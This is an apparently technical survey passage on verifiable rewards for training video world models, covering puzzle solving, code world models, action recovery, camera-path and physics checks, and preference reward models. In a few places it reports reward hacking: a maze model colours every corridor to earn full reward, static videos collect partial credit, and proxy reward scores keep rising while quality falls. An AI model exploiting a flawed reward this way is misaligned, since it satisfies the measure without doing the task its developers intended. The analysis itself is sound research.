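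They call this reward verifiable and say that it avoids a learned judge. It compares the video with a real recording, but it uses a trained network to measure similarity, as LPIPS does. The distance between the robot's planned and actual paths was roughly half that of the original Wan model. Another program recovered the planned path from the generated video, so this measure is at least separate from the reward.

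### Splitting success into parts

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from the same Wan model but gave partial credit differently. Its method, VideoRLVR, checks whether a video obeys the puzzle's rules, so any legal solution counts. The training set had 10,000 examples each of mazes, Sokoban and FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player fills the whole grid by connecting pairs of coloured dots with lines that don't cross.

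Because the researchers generated the puzzles themselves, they could make the videos easy for a program to read without a trained network. The program is given the grid in advance. For a maze, it compares the first and last frames to find the path the model drew. For FlowFree, it takes the average colour of each cell in the last frame. In Sokoban, each frame shows one move, so the program can reconstruct the moves and test each against the rules.

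| Puzzle | Reward | Supervised, 5 passes | Supervised, 10 passes | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Path connection × respect for walls | 66.1% | 69.0% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 0.35 dots kept + 0.30 colours connected + 0.20 grid filled + 0.15 valid paths | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 0.5 boxes on targets + 0.5 legal moves | 2.9% | 2.7% | 6.1% |

The percentages are success rates on 1,000 new puzzles of each kind. Reinforcement learning started from the model trained for five passes through the data, so the fairest comparison is with ten passes of supervised training. Reinforcement learning's advantage on mazes is 3.2 points, small enough that chance could explain part of it. The improvements on FlowFree and Sokoban are clearer, but the final model still fails more than 90% of the time on both.

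Zhu and colleagues also report strong results on a separate visual reasoning benchmark, with an average of 60.2 against 26.2 for CogVideoX1.5. Because CogVideoX1.5 is a different model, the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The "Wan-R1" listed at 31.9% in their table of maze results is the supervised model from *Reasoning via Video*, not the model of the same name that Liu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning.

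Zhu and colleagues updated the model only on the first 10 of 20 denoising steps, when the overall layout takes shape. This cut the time per training step from 156 to 93.5 seconds, and the maze success rate stayed at about 72%.

### When partial credit helps

Both groups compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward. Together with the text games, their results suggest that the starting success rate matters most.

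| Task | Before reinforcement learning | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games | 32.9% | 57.0% | 63.2% |
| Regular mazes (Liu and colleagues) | 33.3% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Mazes (Zhu and colleagues) | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an exact-match reward alone produced 25 of the 27.8 points of improvement. These results don't support their claim that such a reward gives too little signal and brings only limited improvement. The remaining 2.8 points are probably two mazes out of 72. Changing the weight of the KL penalty made a larger difference, taking the score as high as 66.7%.

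GRPO provides a training signal only when rewards differ within a group. If a model solves a third of its mazes, with the same chance on each, 96% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so an all-or-nothing reward provides plenty of signal. At FlowFree's success rate of 2.4%, about two-thirds of groups of 16 contain no successes and therefore provide no signal. The actual share is probably higher, because the few successes are likely to cluster on the easiest puzzles.

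Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores. A FlowFree video that connects four of five colours scores above one that connects two, and training can make the higher-scoring videos more common until complete solutions begin to appear. But partial credit can't replace the first stage of training. When Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Wan model, it solved no mazes exactly.

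A model can earn partial credit without making progress. The FlowFree formula gives 0.35 to a video in which nothing happens, because all the dots stay in place. In Sokoban, a player who makes legal moves but never pushes a box onto a target earns 0.5. Training could stall at these scores if the next improvement is hard to find.

A model can also lose some of one part of the reward while gaining more from another. In Liu and colleagues' Sokoban videos, the share of the background that stayed unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. This share has a weight of 0.2, so the drop lowers the reward by about 0.04, while an exact solution adds 0.3 for the match alone. Liu and colleagues say the drop needs further investigation.

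Multiplying the parts of a reward instead of adding them makes a high score on one part compensate less for a low score on another. A path that connects start and goal but cuts through walls might score 1 for connection and 0.2 for avoiding walls. The average is 0.6, but the product is 0.2. Zhu and colleagues chose the product for mazes because it separates good videos from flawed ones more sharply.

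Even so, one of their models, trained without the KL penalty, learned to colour every corridor of the maze. This earns the maximum reward because it connects start and goal without touching a wall, and the reward doesn't require the path to be a single route. Partial credit didn't cause the problem. The all-or-nothing test, as the paper describes it, also requires only a connected path that respects the walls, so a fully coloured maze would pass it too.

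### World models written as code

If a world model is a program, its predictions can be checked without reading a video. A code world model is a function, written by a language model, that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The state consists of named variables, such as the position of each piece on a board, so a test can check whether the predicted state exactly matches the recorded one. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) counts such a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition.

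Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, built a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. It first plays a few games with random moves and records them. A language model then reads the rules and the recordings and writes the program. For every recorded transition, the system automatically creates tests of the next state, the legal moves and the reward. Each test either passes or fails, and the error message from a failure goes back to the language model, which tries again until all tests pass or the budget runs out.

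The share of passed tests acts as a reward, but this isn't reinforcement learning because the language model's parameters don't change. A planning program then uses the finished code to look ahead and choose moves. In nine of ten games, this program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

A correct program also doesn't accumulate errors during a rollout. If a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps, only about 36% of its 20-step rollouts are free of errors, whereas a program with the right rules stays correct at any length. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small simulations, such as a software team with a backlog and bugs. The programs were exact on all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while the same language model made at least one error in every rollout when it predicted each state directly.

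The language model that wrote the programs had read the rules, which gave them an important advantage. When Schwoebel and colleagues instead gave it only 1,000 recorded transitions from one of the simulations, its programs answered 43% of the test questions correctly, down from 100%. A larger model did no better. The recordings came from random actions, which rarely led to the situations that would reveal the missing rule.

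#### Passing every test and still losing

A program can therefore reproduce all its recordings and still be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures how much this can matter, using a small board game with an added rule. If the game reaches its move limit, the remaining pieces determine the winner. This rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players.

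A program without this rule can pass every test if the random sample happens not to include such a game. It was also correct on at least 98% of the states that the planner visited. Yet a planner using it won only 40.4% of its games against one with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules. Aguilar Martín gives the expected harm as

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N,$$

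where the play cost is the drop in win rate (here 0.091), the rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and $N$ is the number of games in the test. With 20 random games, the chance of missing the rule is 60%, and the expected drop is 5.5 percentage points. With 100 games, the drop is 0.7 points. But a rule that appears in one random game in 10,000 would escape a test of 100 games 99% of the time.

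The formula applies only to rules that don't appear in the sample. In other runs, the sample included examples of the rule, but the language model still left it out. Stating the rule in the prompt solved the problem. Choosing better test games also helps. In a second game, a faulty function passed 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

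#### Hidden states and pixels

Exact testing also requires a record of the state. In poker, players can't see each other's cards. If the recordings include everyone's cards, the tests work as before. Otherwise, Lehrach and colleagues have to drop the tests of how one hidden state leads to the next. They instead have the language model write a second function that guesses the hidden events from what the player saw, and test whether running the game with those guesses reproduces the player's observations. A wrong guess can pass because several different hands can fit the same observations.

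Camera images have no named variables to compare. *Mind-Studio* (2026) writes code world models for Atari games, but another program first extracts the objects from the screen or the game's memory. If that program misses a ball, the code can pass all its tests and still describe a game without the ball. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that each code world model covers only one environment, while learned models can absorb dynamics that nobody has written down.

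*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026) divides the work between code and a video model. A language model writes and revises code that tracks the world's state and rules. A simple program uses this state to draw a rough video showing where everything is and how the camera moves, and a trained video model turns the rough video into realistic footage. If a player assassinates a city's ruler and leaves, the code can keep the throne empty for as long as the player is away.

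Tests can check exactly whether the code recorded the ruler's death and whether the rough video has the throne in the right place, but they can't check the final footage this way. Checking whether the video model has put someone back on the throne would require recognising a person in the generated frames, which again takes a trained network. Chen and colleagues looked at examples to judge how well their footage followed the rough video.

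## What can be checked when no correct video exists?

Suppose a player in a generated Minecraft world walks around a hill, and the model has to show what lies behind it, which could be a lake, a forest or a village. If nobody recorded that walk, there is no correct frame to compare the prediction with. Even a recording would be a poor reference, because it shows only one of many acceptable landscapes. A reward such as LPIPS would penalize the model for drawing a convincing forest where the recording shows a lake. Interactive simulators constantly face this problem because their users choose actions that no recording contains.

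The developer still knows some things about the video in advance, and a program can check those.

| What the developer knows in advance | What a program checks |
|---|---|
| The action that the model received | Whether a second model can recover that action from the video |
| What the robot's joints can do | Whether the movements are smooth and within the robot's limits |
| That a series of actions cancels out | Whether the view returns to where it started |
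| How a falling or sliding object moves | Whether its acceleration stays constant |
| That walls and furniture are rigid | Whether the frames fit a single 3D scene |

### Recovering the action

An inverse dynamics model infers the player's action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than generating the video, because the model is given the result of the action as well as the starting point, and it chooses from a short list of keys and mouse movements. For RLIR, Ye and colleagues used one from VPT, an earlier Minecraft project that trained it on 2,000 hours of gameplay. In VPT's own tests, it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly.

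The world model receives a first frame and a series of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and generates a video. The inverse dynamics model then reads the actions $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_n$ back from the video, and the reward is the share that match:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i].$$

If the world model receives 15 actions and a second model recovers 12 of them from the generated video, the reward is 0.8. The reward doesn't depend on recorded footage, so the land behind a hill can look like anything as long as the video shows the player walking around the hill.

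The reward also detects some visual faults. In one example, Ye and colleagues took an image of a player chopping at a tree and edited out the cracks that should appear in the trunk. The inverse dynamics model then classified the action as "attack" combined with "back" instead of "attack" alone, so the frame received no reward.

They trained two kinds of Minecraft model this way. MineWorld predicts tokens, and NFD is the diffusion model mentioned earlier. The table shows the F1 score of the recovered actions and FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better).

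| Model | Parameters | F1 before | F1 after | FVD before | FVD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | 300 million | 0.70 | 0.77 | 246 | 231 |
| MineWorld | 700 million | 0.70 | 0.81 | 231 | 207 |
| MineWorld | 1.2 billion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 227 | 205 |
| NFD | 310 million | 0.69 | 0.76 | 212 | 195 |
| NFD | 774 million | 0.77 | 0.83 | 184 | 180 |

The F1 gain for the largest MineWorld model is probably larger than reported. Its precision and recall before training were both 0.73, and with the usual ways of averaging, F1 can't be higher than both. The starting F1 of 0.76 is therefore likely a misprint for 0.73.

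The inverse dynamics model also makes mistakes on real gameplay, where its F1 is only 0.87. Ye and colleagues treat this score as the upper limit for their method, and their best model comes close to it. Generated videos could score higher if their actions were easier to recognize than those in real gameplay, but a score above 0.87 would no longer indicate greater realism.

The inverse dynamics model supplied both the reward and the F1 scores, so the F1 gains mainly show that the training worked. FVD is a more independent measure, and it improved for all five models, though only slightly for the largest NFD. Human raters also preferred the trained models for both action following and visual quality, but they judged only 10 videos for each of the two kinds of model. Ye and colleagues found RLIR more effective than a pixel-based reward and a preference reward, as the next section discusses.

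The reward depends on actions having visible effects. If a player presses "forward" while standing against a wall, a correct video shows no movement, so the inverse dynamics model can't recover the action. Ye and colleagues removed static scenes and menu screens from their training data because their inverse dynamics model couldn't process them. The reward is also a poor check on anything the player didn't cause. For example, a cow could vanish from a field without changing the recovered action. Each new game or robot needs its own inverse dynamics model, which must be trained on recordings with labelled actions.

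### Recovering the camera's path

In many interactive world models, the user's actions only move the camera. General-purpose 3D models can estimate a camera's path from almost any footage, so no one has to train an inverse dynamics model for each environment. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used these estimates to train WorldPlay, an open world model in which users can move in four directions and turn in four.

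A 3D model estimates the camera's path in a generated clip, and a program converts that path back into user actions. A turn of more than one degree between frames counts as a rotation. Movement is harder to classify because the estimated distances have a different scale in every scene, so the program tries five thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.05, and accepts the movement if it matches the command under any of them. The reward is the average of the rotation and movement accuracies.

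Training required only 4,000 images with captions and randomly constructed series of actions, and no video. It took three days on 64 H20 GPUs. The table shows the share of actions that two versions of WorldPlay followed correctly over 381 frames. An example of a combined action is walking forward while moving left.

| Version of WorldPlay | Simple actions, before | After | Combined actions, before | After |
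|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (8 billion parameters) | 64.3% | 76.6% | 19.7% | 54.8% |
| Wan2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 55.6% | 63.9% | 19.6% | 42.9% |

According to Wang and colleagues, a model that scores around 20% mostly fails to follow instructions, while one that scores 50% to 60% mostly reacts too late when the action changes. As with RLIR, the test used the same kind of score as the training.

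DanceGRPO starts every candidate video in a group from the same noise. The randomness it added during denoising changed WorldPlay's scenery but left the camera's movement almost the same, so the candidates earned similar rewards, and accuracy on combined actions rose only from 19.7% to 20.0%. WorldCompass instead used the DiffusionNFT loss and gave each candidate different starting noise. It also scored one clip at a time. When each long video received a single score, accuracy fell to 12.5%, because an average over many clips doesn't show which of them went wrong.

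The reward is only partly verifiable, because a third of its weight goes to HPSv3, a network trained on human preferences that scores how the frames look. With the camera reward alone, picture quality fell sharply and accuracy reached only 36.4%. Neither the camera reward nor HPSv3 measures how much a scene changes over a long rollout. Extensive training on long videos also made picture quality decline, so the researchers trained for fewer steps at a lower learning rate.

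#### Measuring the distance from a requested path

Counting correct actions mostly ignores how far the camera moved. If the user specifies an exact path, a program can measure how much the path recovered from the video differs from it. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) distinguishes absolute error, which compares where the camera is at each moment, from relative error, which compares how it moves from one frame to the next.

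Suppose the camera turns five degrees too far in the first step and then follows its instructions perfectly. Absolute error counts those five degrees in every later frame, but relative error counts them once. The paper favours relative error because absolute error can reward a path with the right overall shape but the wrong motion between frames. Over a long rollout, however, relative error can hide a slow drift. An error of 0.1 degrees per frame is negligible each time but adds up to 38 degrees over 381 frames.

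*Geo-Align* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a model that takes an existing video and shows the same events along a new camera path. Supervised training would need recordings of the same event from several viewpoints, which are scarce, but training with the reward needs only ordinary videos. For camera-controlled models, *WorldReward* (2026) instead trains a vision-language judge to decide whether each clip matches its action.

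### Rewarding movements that a robot can perform

Sometimes there is no commanded action to recover. *EVA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model that plans for a robot. The model takes camera images and an instruction, such as to place a computer mouse on a pad, and generates a video of the robot doing it. An inverse dynamics model then turns the video into joint commands, which the robot carries out. Like the maze models in the previous section, the video model chooses the actions itself, so it isn't strictly a world model.

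The reward uses what the developer knows about the robot. A program computes the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of each joint from the recovered commands. In the main experiments, the reward is

$$R = -\left(0.5\,P_{\text{jerk}} + 0.25\,P_{\text{acc}} + 2\,P_{\text{speed limit}} + P_{\text{acc limit}}\right).$$

The first two penalties grow with jerk and acceleration. The other two are zero until a joint exceeds the robot's limits.

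Suppose a joint should move through 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 radians at 16 commands per second. Its speed is constant, so its acceleration is zero. If the generated arm bends out of shape for one frame, the inverse dynamics model might output 0.25 instead of 0.20. The two accelerations computed from these four positions then become 12.8 and −25.6 radians per second squared. An error of about three degrees in a single frame therefore causes a large penalty, so the reward discourages deformed arms without checking the picture directly.

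In blind ratings of 210 videos, the share with a plausible arm and continuous movement rose from 70.5% to 91.4%. The share with plausible contact between robot and objects rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%, and instruction following hardly changed. One would expect this pattern from a reward based only on joint movements.

The simulated robot's success rate also rose, from 45.8% to 52.3% over 21 tasks with 50 attempts each. It improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on one. Because the same inverse dynamics model supplied the reward and controlled the robot, the video model might have learned only to make videos that suit that inverse dynamics model. Wang and colleagues tested this with a second inverse dynamics model of a different design, which had played no part in the training. Success still rose from 43.5% to 49.7%, which is good evidence that the videos had improved. The RLIR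 and WorldCompass experiments lack this safeguard.

Reinforcement learning may not have been essential. When the researchers added the same reward to ordinary supervised training, success reached 50.3%, two points below reinforcement learning, and that gap is small enough to be chance. Just smoothing the recovered commands didn't help. On three tasks, success fell from 53.0% to 51.7% with smoothing, while the trained model reached 65.0%.

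A smooth movement can still miss the object, and a robot that barely moves gets almost no penalty. Both failures appeared when training went on too long. The researchers therefore checked a separate set of videos for intact arms and progress on the task, and stopped training when these no longer improved.

#### Comparing touch with sight

A check can also select videos without training the model that made them. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built a world model that generates footage from two cameras together with readings from touch sensors on the robot's gripper. No correct recording exists for these sequences, but the footage and the touch readings should agree, so a program rejects any sequence where they don't. For example, if the gripper visibly closes on an egg, the sensors should register contact at the same time. Other checks test whether the readings resemble those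 of real sensors, whether the force suits the task, and whether the video looks plausible.

The researchers then trained four robot policies on real demonstrations plus an equal number of generated ones and tested them on five real tasks.

| Training data | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 19.4% |
| With unfiltered generated data | 22.9% |
| With filtered generated data | 33.8% |

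Filtering accounted for most of the gain. Several of the checks use trained networks, including a vision-language model trained on about 900 human-rated videos, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing touch with sight.

### Going out and coming back

Recovering actions one at a time doesn't reveal slow drift. A camera can appear to turn right and then left at the proper moments and still end up facing a different wall. *WorldCycle* detects this drift by using the cancelling actions described earlier and comparing the last view with the first, which it must match.

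The method needs a way to measure how far apart two views are. A tracking program follows points from one frame to the other, and the distance $d$ is how far they have moved on average, divided by the sum of the image's height and width. If a sequence has $m$ actions followed by their inverses, the spatial reward is

$$R_{\text{spatial}} = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} \exp\left[-\alpha\, d(o_i, o_{2m-i})\right],$$

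where $o_i$ is the view after $i$ actions and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. For two actions and their inverses, the program compares view 0 with view 4 and view 1 with view 3. It also compares view 2 with itself, which always gives the maximum. Comparing the views along the way helps to locate the start of an error, which the last frame alone can't do.

A second reward repeats the whole sequence up to eight times:

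$$R_{\text{temporal}} = \underset{k\,\ge\,2,\;\;0\,\le\,i\,\le\,L}{\text{mean}}\; e^{-\alpha\, d(o_{k,i},\;o_{1,i})}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of one sequence, and $o_{k,i}$ is the view after $i$ actions in repetition $k$. The average covers every repetition after the first, each compared with the first. If the program compared each repetition only with the one before it, small shifts could add up to a large one with little penalty.

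The temporal reward helps little until the model can complete a single round trip, so it starts only after 300 training steps. The round trips also vary in length, because otherwise the model might learn when to turn back instead of which actions are opposites.

A model that ignored every command would end exactly at its starting view. *WorldCycle* therefore adds the action reward from WorldCompass, with twice the weight of the spatial reward, and the HPSv3 score for visual quality.

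#### Results on CycleBench

The researchers also built CycleBench, a test with 380 starting images and 47 action sequences. Some sequences retrace their path, and others follow a loop such as a rectangle, so that playing the video backwards wouldn't be enough. A different matching program from the one used in training measures the distances. The table compares the original WorldPlay with the two versions trained with reinforcement learning. Endpoint error is the distance between the first and last views.

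| Measure | WorldPlay | WorldCompass | WorldCycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint error, 125 frames | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| Endpoint error, 253 frames | 0.092 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| Action accuracy, 125 frames | 0.635 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Action accuracy, combined actions | 0.136 | about 0.50 | 0.553 |

The paper gives the distances in pixels, but values this small are more likely to be fractions of the image size.

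WorldCompass halved the endpoint error on short videos without any reward for returning, evidently because following each action more accurately brings the camera closer to where it should be. The round-trip rewards then removed about a third of the remaining error. For combined actions, WorldCompass accounts for most of the increase from 0.136 to 0.553, rather than the round-trip rewards, and WorldCycle's reward includes the WorldCompass score. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better. Lingbot World v2, with 14 billion parameters to WorldPlay's 8 billion, had an endpoint error of 0.198 on short videos.

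Over 381 frames, WorldCycle reduced WorldPlay's endpoint error from 0.302 to 0.163, but raised action accuracy only from 0.073 to 0.095. Such low accuracy is hard to reconcile with the WorldCompass experiments, in which WorldPlay followed 64.3% of simple actions over the same number of frames. The tests use different series of actions. But WorldPlay's action accuracy was 0.695 at 253 frames, and Lingbot's also fell, from 0.480 at 253 frames to 0.033 at 381, so something about the long test or its scoring may be responsible.

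The method applies only to motion that the user can reverse. Moving a gripper back doesn't restore a broken egg or an overturned cup. A busy street should also look different when the camera returns to the same spot, because the cars have moved. The method also doesn't test whether the places between the start and the turning point are realistic. If the camera goes around a hill and back, any landscape behind the hill passes as long as it looks the same in both directions.

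### Obeying the laws of motion

Physics offers rules for events that can't be reversed. Near the ground, and without air resistance, a thrown ball has a constant downward acceleration. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, turned this into a training signal called NewtonRewards. A network estimates the optical flow $\phi_t$, which is how far each pixel moves between frame $t$ and the next. If acceleration is constant, this movement changes by the same amount each time, so

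$$\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1} = 0.$$

Suppose a ball moves down by 2, 4 and then 6 pixels. The formula gives 6 − 8 + 2, or 0. If it moves by 2, 4 and then 4 pixels, the result is −2, and training penalises the square of that result.

Le and colleagues call this a verifiable reward. Because the flow network is differentiable, they send gradients through it into the video model instead of using a policy gradient. They trained OpenSora, an open video generator, on 50,000 simulated videos of objects that fall, fly through the air, or slide up or down a ramp.

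The constant-acceleration rule doesn't include the strength of gravity, so a ball that hovers in the air satisfies it, and so does one that falls at half the correct rate. When Le and colleagues used the rule alone, objects began to vanish, since a missing object has no changing acceleration. The formula may have encouraged this because it compares the same pixel at three moments. A small ball crosses a pixel in a frame or two, so even a perfect fall produces some error, which disappears if the ball does.

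The paper therefore adds a second term, which compares the visual features of the generated video with those of a simulated one. This term is described as a stand-in for the conservation of mass. It prevents the objects from vanishing, but it requires a correct video for comparison, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

| Training (lower is better) | Position error | Speed error | Acceleration error |
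|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Optical flow matched to the simulation | 0.104 | 0.280 | 2.72 |
| Acceleration rule only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Visual features only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Acceleration rule and visual features | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |

The combination had the lowest position and speed errors. A reward from the earlier PISA project, which matches the optical flow to the simulation, did better on acceleration. The rule alone had the lowest acceleration error, even though objects vanished, so that measure can be misleading by itself. The overall improvement is modest, with the generated object's outline overlapping the correct one by 12.7%, up from 11.0%.

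With faster throws, steeper ramps and other conditions outside the training range, the acceleration error fell by 16% and the position error by 7%. This suggests the model learned more than the speeds and heights in its training videos. But every scene had a fixed camera and a still background. If the camera moved, the background's flow would mix with the object's. The rule also fails as soon as an object hits the floor, and even the highest fall in the training set, from 1.5 metres, takes only about 0.55 seconds of a two-second clip.

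### Fitting all the frames into one scene

Another rule comes from geometry. A table shouldn't change shape when the camera moves around it. To check this, a trained geometry model estimates the camera's position in each frame and the 3D position of each pixel. A program then calculates where the points from one frame should appear in another and compares the result with that frame. If a table leg has moved or grown, the two won't match. This mismatch is called reprojection error.

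*VGGRPO*, from researchers at Google and several universities, uses reprojection as one of two rewards for training video generators with GRPO. The other rewards steady camera movement. If $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the camera's movement between two frames and $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the change from the previous movement, the unsteadiness of a video with $T$ frames is

$$e = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{i=2}^{T-1} \frac{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\| + \|\mathbf{v}_{i-1}\|}.$$

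A camera that moves by 1 unit each time scores 0. If it moves by 1 and then by 3 in the same direction, that step contributes 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. Because of the division, the unknown scale of the scene doesn't affect the score. A similar formula covers rotation. This reward would need to be changed for a world model with live controls, because a user who suddenly turns around expects the view to turn just as suddenly.

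Geometry models normally work on finished images, so using one to check candidate videos would require decoding every video first. *VGGRPO* avoids this by replacing the geometry model's first layers with a small network that takes the compressed video as input. The method improved camera stability and geometric consistency in still and moving scenes.

Moving objects complicate the check, because a person who walks across the room breaks the rule even if the video has no fault. *VGGRPO* can use a geometry model that also estimates how points in the scene move. *WorldAlign* (2026) instead tracks moving subjects and masks them out, so that reprojection covers only parts that should stay still. It also requires a minimum amount of camera movement, because a camera that hardly moves produces little reprojection error even if the scene has no consistent shape.

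Both methods compare the video with a 3D scene that the geometry model has inferred from that same video. The target therefore depends on the world model's output, unlike a recorded frame or a commanded action. The check can detect a wall that bends as the camera moves past it, but not a door that stays in the wrong place throughout the video. The geometry model's mistakes also carry over into the check.

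## How do verifiable rewards compare with human preferences?

A generated video can follow every command, return to its starting view and keep its walls rigid, but still look bad. People can notice these faults without a recording or rule to compare the video with. A reward model trained on their preferences can score any video, even when nobody knows the correct outcome.

### Building a preference model for video

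Developers generate several videos for the same prompt, usually with different models, and ask people which they prefer. They then take a vision-language model, replace its text output with a number, and train it to give the preferred video the higher number. In the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer video A to video B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

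where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. If A scores 2 points more than B, the network predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, which suits GRPO because it also compares samples only with each other.

VideoAlign is a preference model of this kind. Ye and colleagues, who compared it with their own RLIR, report that it was trained on 180,000 human annotations and gives separate scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with a text prompt. Their Minecraft models receive keypresses instead of text, so they used the average of the first two scores as the reward. That average doesn't depend on the action, so a smooth, attractive turn to the right can score well even if the player pressed "left".

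Developers can often predict a verifier's errors from its definition. For example, LPIPS undervalues small objects. A preference model's errors depend instead on which videos people compared. VideoAlign was trained to judge videos made from text prompts, so its scores for blocky Minecraft landscapes may mean little.

The two kinds of reward also differ in whether the score has a limit. When a program scores a video by comparing it with a recording, no video can score higher than an exact copy. A preference score usually has no such limit, so training can keep raising it long after people would stop seeing any improvement.

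Preference models have the technical advantage of being differentiable. *WorldModelBench* (2025) fine-tuned a judge on human data and sent gradients from its scores directly into a video diffusion model. These gradients give the video model much more information than a single number per video, but they also give it precise directions for exploiting any flaw in the judge.

### When the score rises and quality falls

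The classic study of this problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much. It trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

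For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Beyond that point, more training makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't produce better answers at the same distance from the starting point.

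Selection explains part of this. Suppose 16 videos are equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 points too high. Training reinforces the video with that score, along with whatever caused the error. Verifiable rewards can be overoptimised in the same way if the verifier makes mistakes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write code that draws short physics scenes, in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*. One judge read only the code, while others watched the finished animation. Training against the code-reading judge produced rewards at least as high as training against the others, but worse animations.

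*RoboAlign-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot world model on scores from a small reward model that imitates a larger judge. The larger judge gave the final world model 8.09 out of 10 when the reward model stayed fixed, and 8.52 when the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on the world model's latest videos. This suggests that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training produces videos unlike those it learned from.

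### Three rewards in Minecraft

Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward most directly. They trained MineWorld (700 million parameters) and NFD (774 million) with three rewards: the pixel difference plus LPIPS from RLVR-World, the VideoAlign score, and their own RLIR reward, which checks whether an inverse dynamics model can recover the player's actions.

| Reward | MineWorld F1 | MineWorld FVD | MineWorld PSNR | NFD F1 | NFD FVD | NFD PSNR |
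|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 231 | 15.32 | 0.77 | 184 | 16.95 |
| Pixel difference and LPIPS | 0.71 | 228 | 15.47 | 0.77 | 193 | 17.09 |
| VideoAlign | 0.73 | 219 | 15.50 | 0.76 | 181 | 17.45 |
| RLIR | 0.81 | 207 | 15.78 | 0.83 | 180 | 17.48 |

RLIR clearly scored highest on F1, which measures action following, but the inverse dynamics model that computed the F1 scores also supplied RLIR's reward, an advantage neither of the other rewards had. On NFD, RLIR and VideoAlign scored almost the same on the measures that don't use the inverse dynamics model. On MineWorld, RLIR did better on those measures too, and improved FVD about twice as much as VideoAlign did.

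The small human study can't settle the matter, because raters saw no videos from the VideoAlign or pixel-reward versions.

Tuning may also have mattered. When Ye and colleagues added a small KL penalty to RLIR in a separate test, the same MineWorld model reached an F1 of only 0.73, matching the VideoAlign result. One training setting therefore made as much difference as the choice between these two rewards. Ye and colleagues don't report tuning the other two rewards separately. RLIR also achieved a better PSNR than the pixel reward, which is odd because PSNR measures pixel error and models usually improve most on the metric they are trained on. The pixel-reward runs may not have learned much.

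Ye and colleagues blame VideoAlign's weak result on noise and bias in human ratings, and on people's difficulty seeing small differences in motion. A simpler explanation is that VideoAlign doesn't take the player's action into account. Even perfect ratings of quality and smoothness wouldn't show whether the video followed the player's key press. Ye and colleagues also argue that RLIR gives feedback on each frame, while VideoAlign judges the whole video. But RLIR averages its frame scores before the update, so each video still gets a single score.

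The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a reward measuring action following improved action following, while a general preference model did not do so consistently. It is weaker evidence about human preferences in general, because the preference model, VideoAlign, was not trained to judge whether a video follows an action.

### Why pixel rewards worked better on robots

The same pixel reward clearly improved the robot videos in RLVR-World but helped little in Minecraft. One of several reasons Ye and colleagues give is that the reward measures nearly the same thing as likelihood training, which had already brought the Minecraft model close to the best it could do. This can't explain the difference, because the robot model had also gone through likelihood training and still improved.

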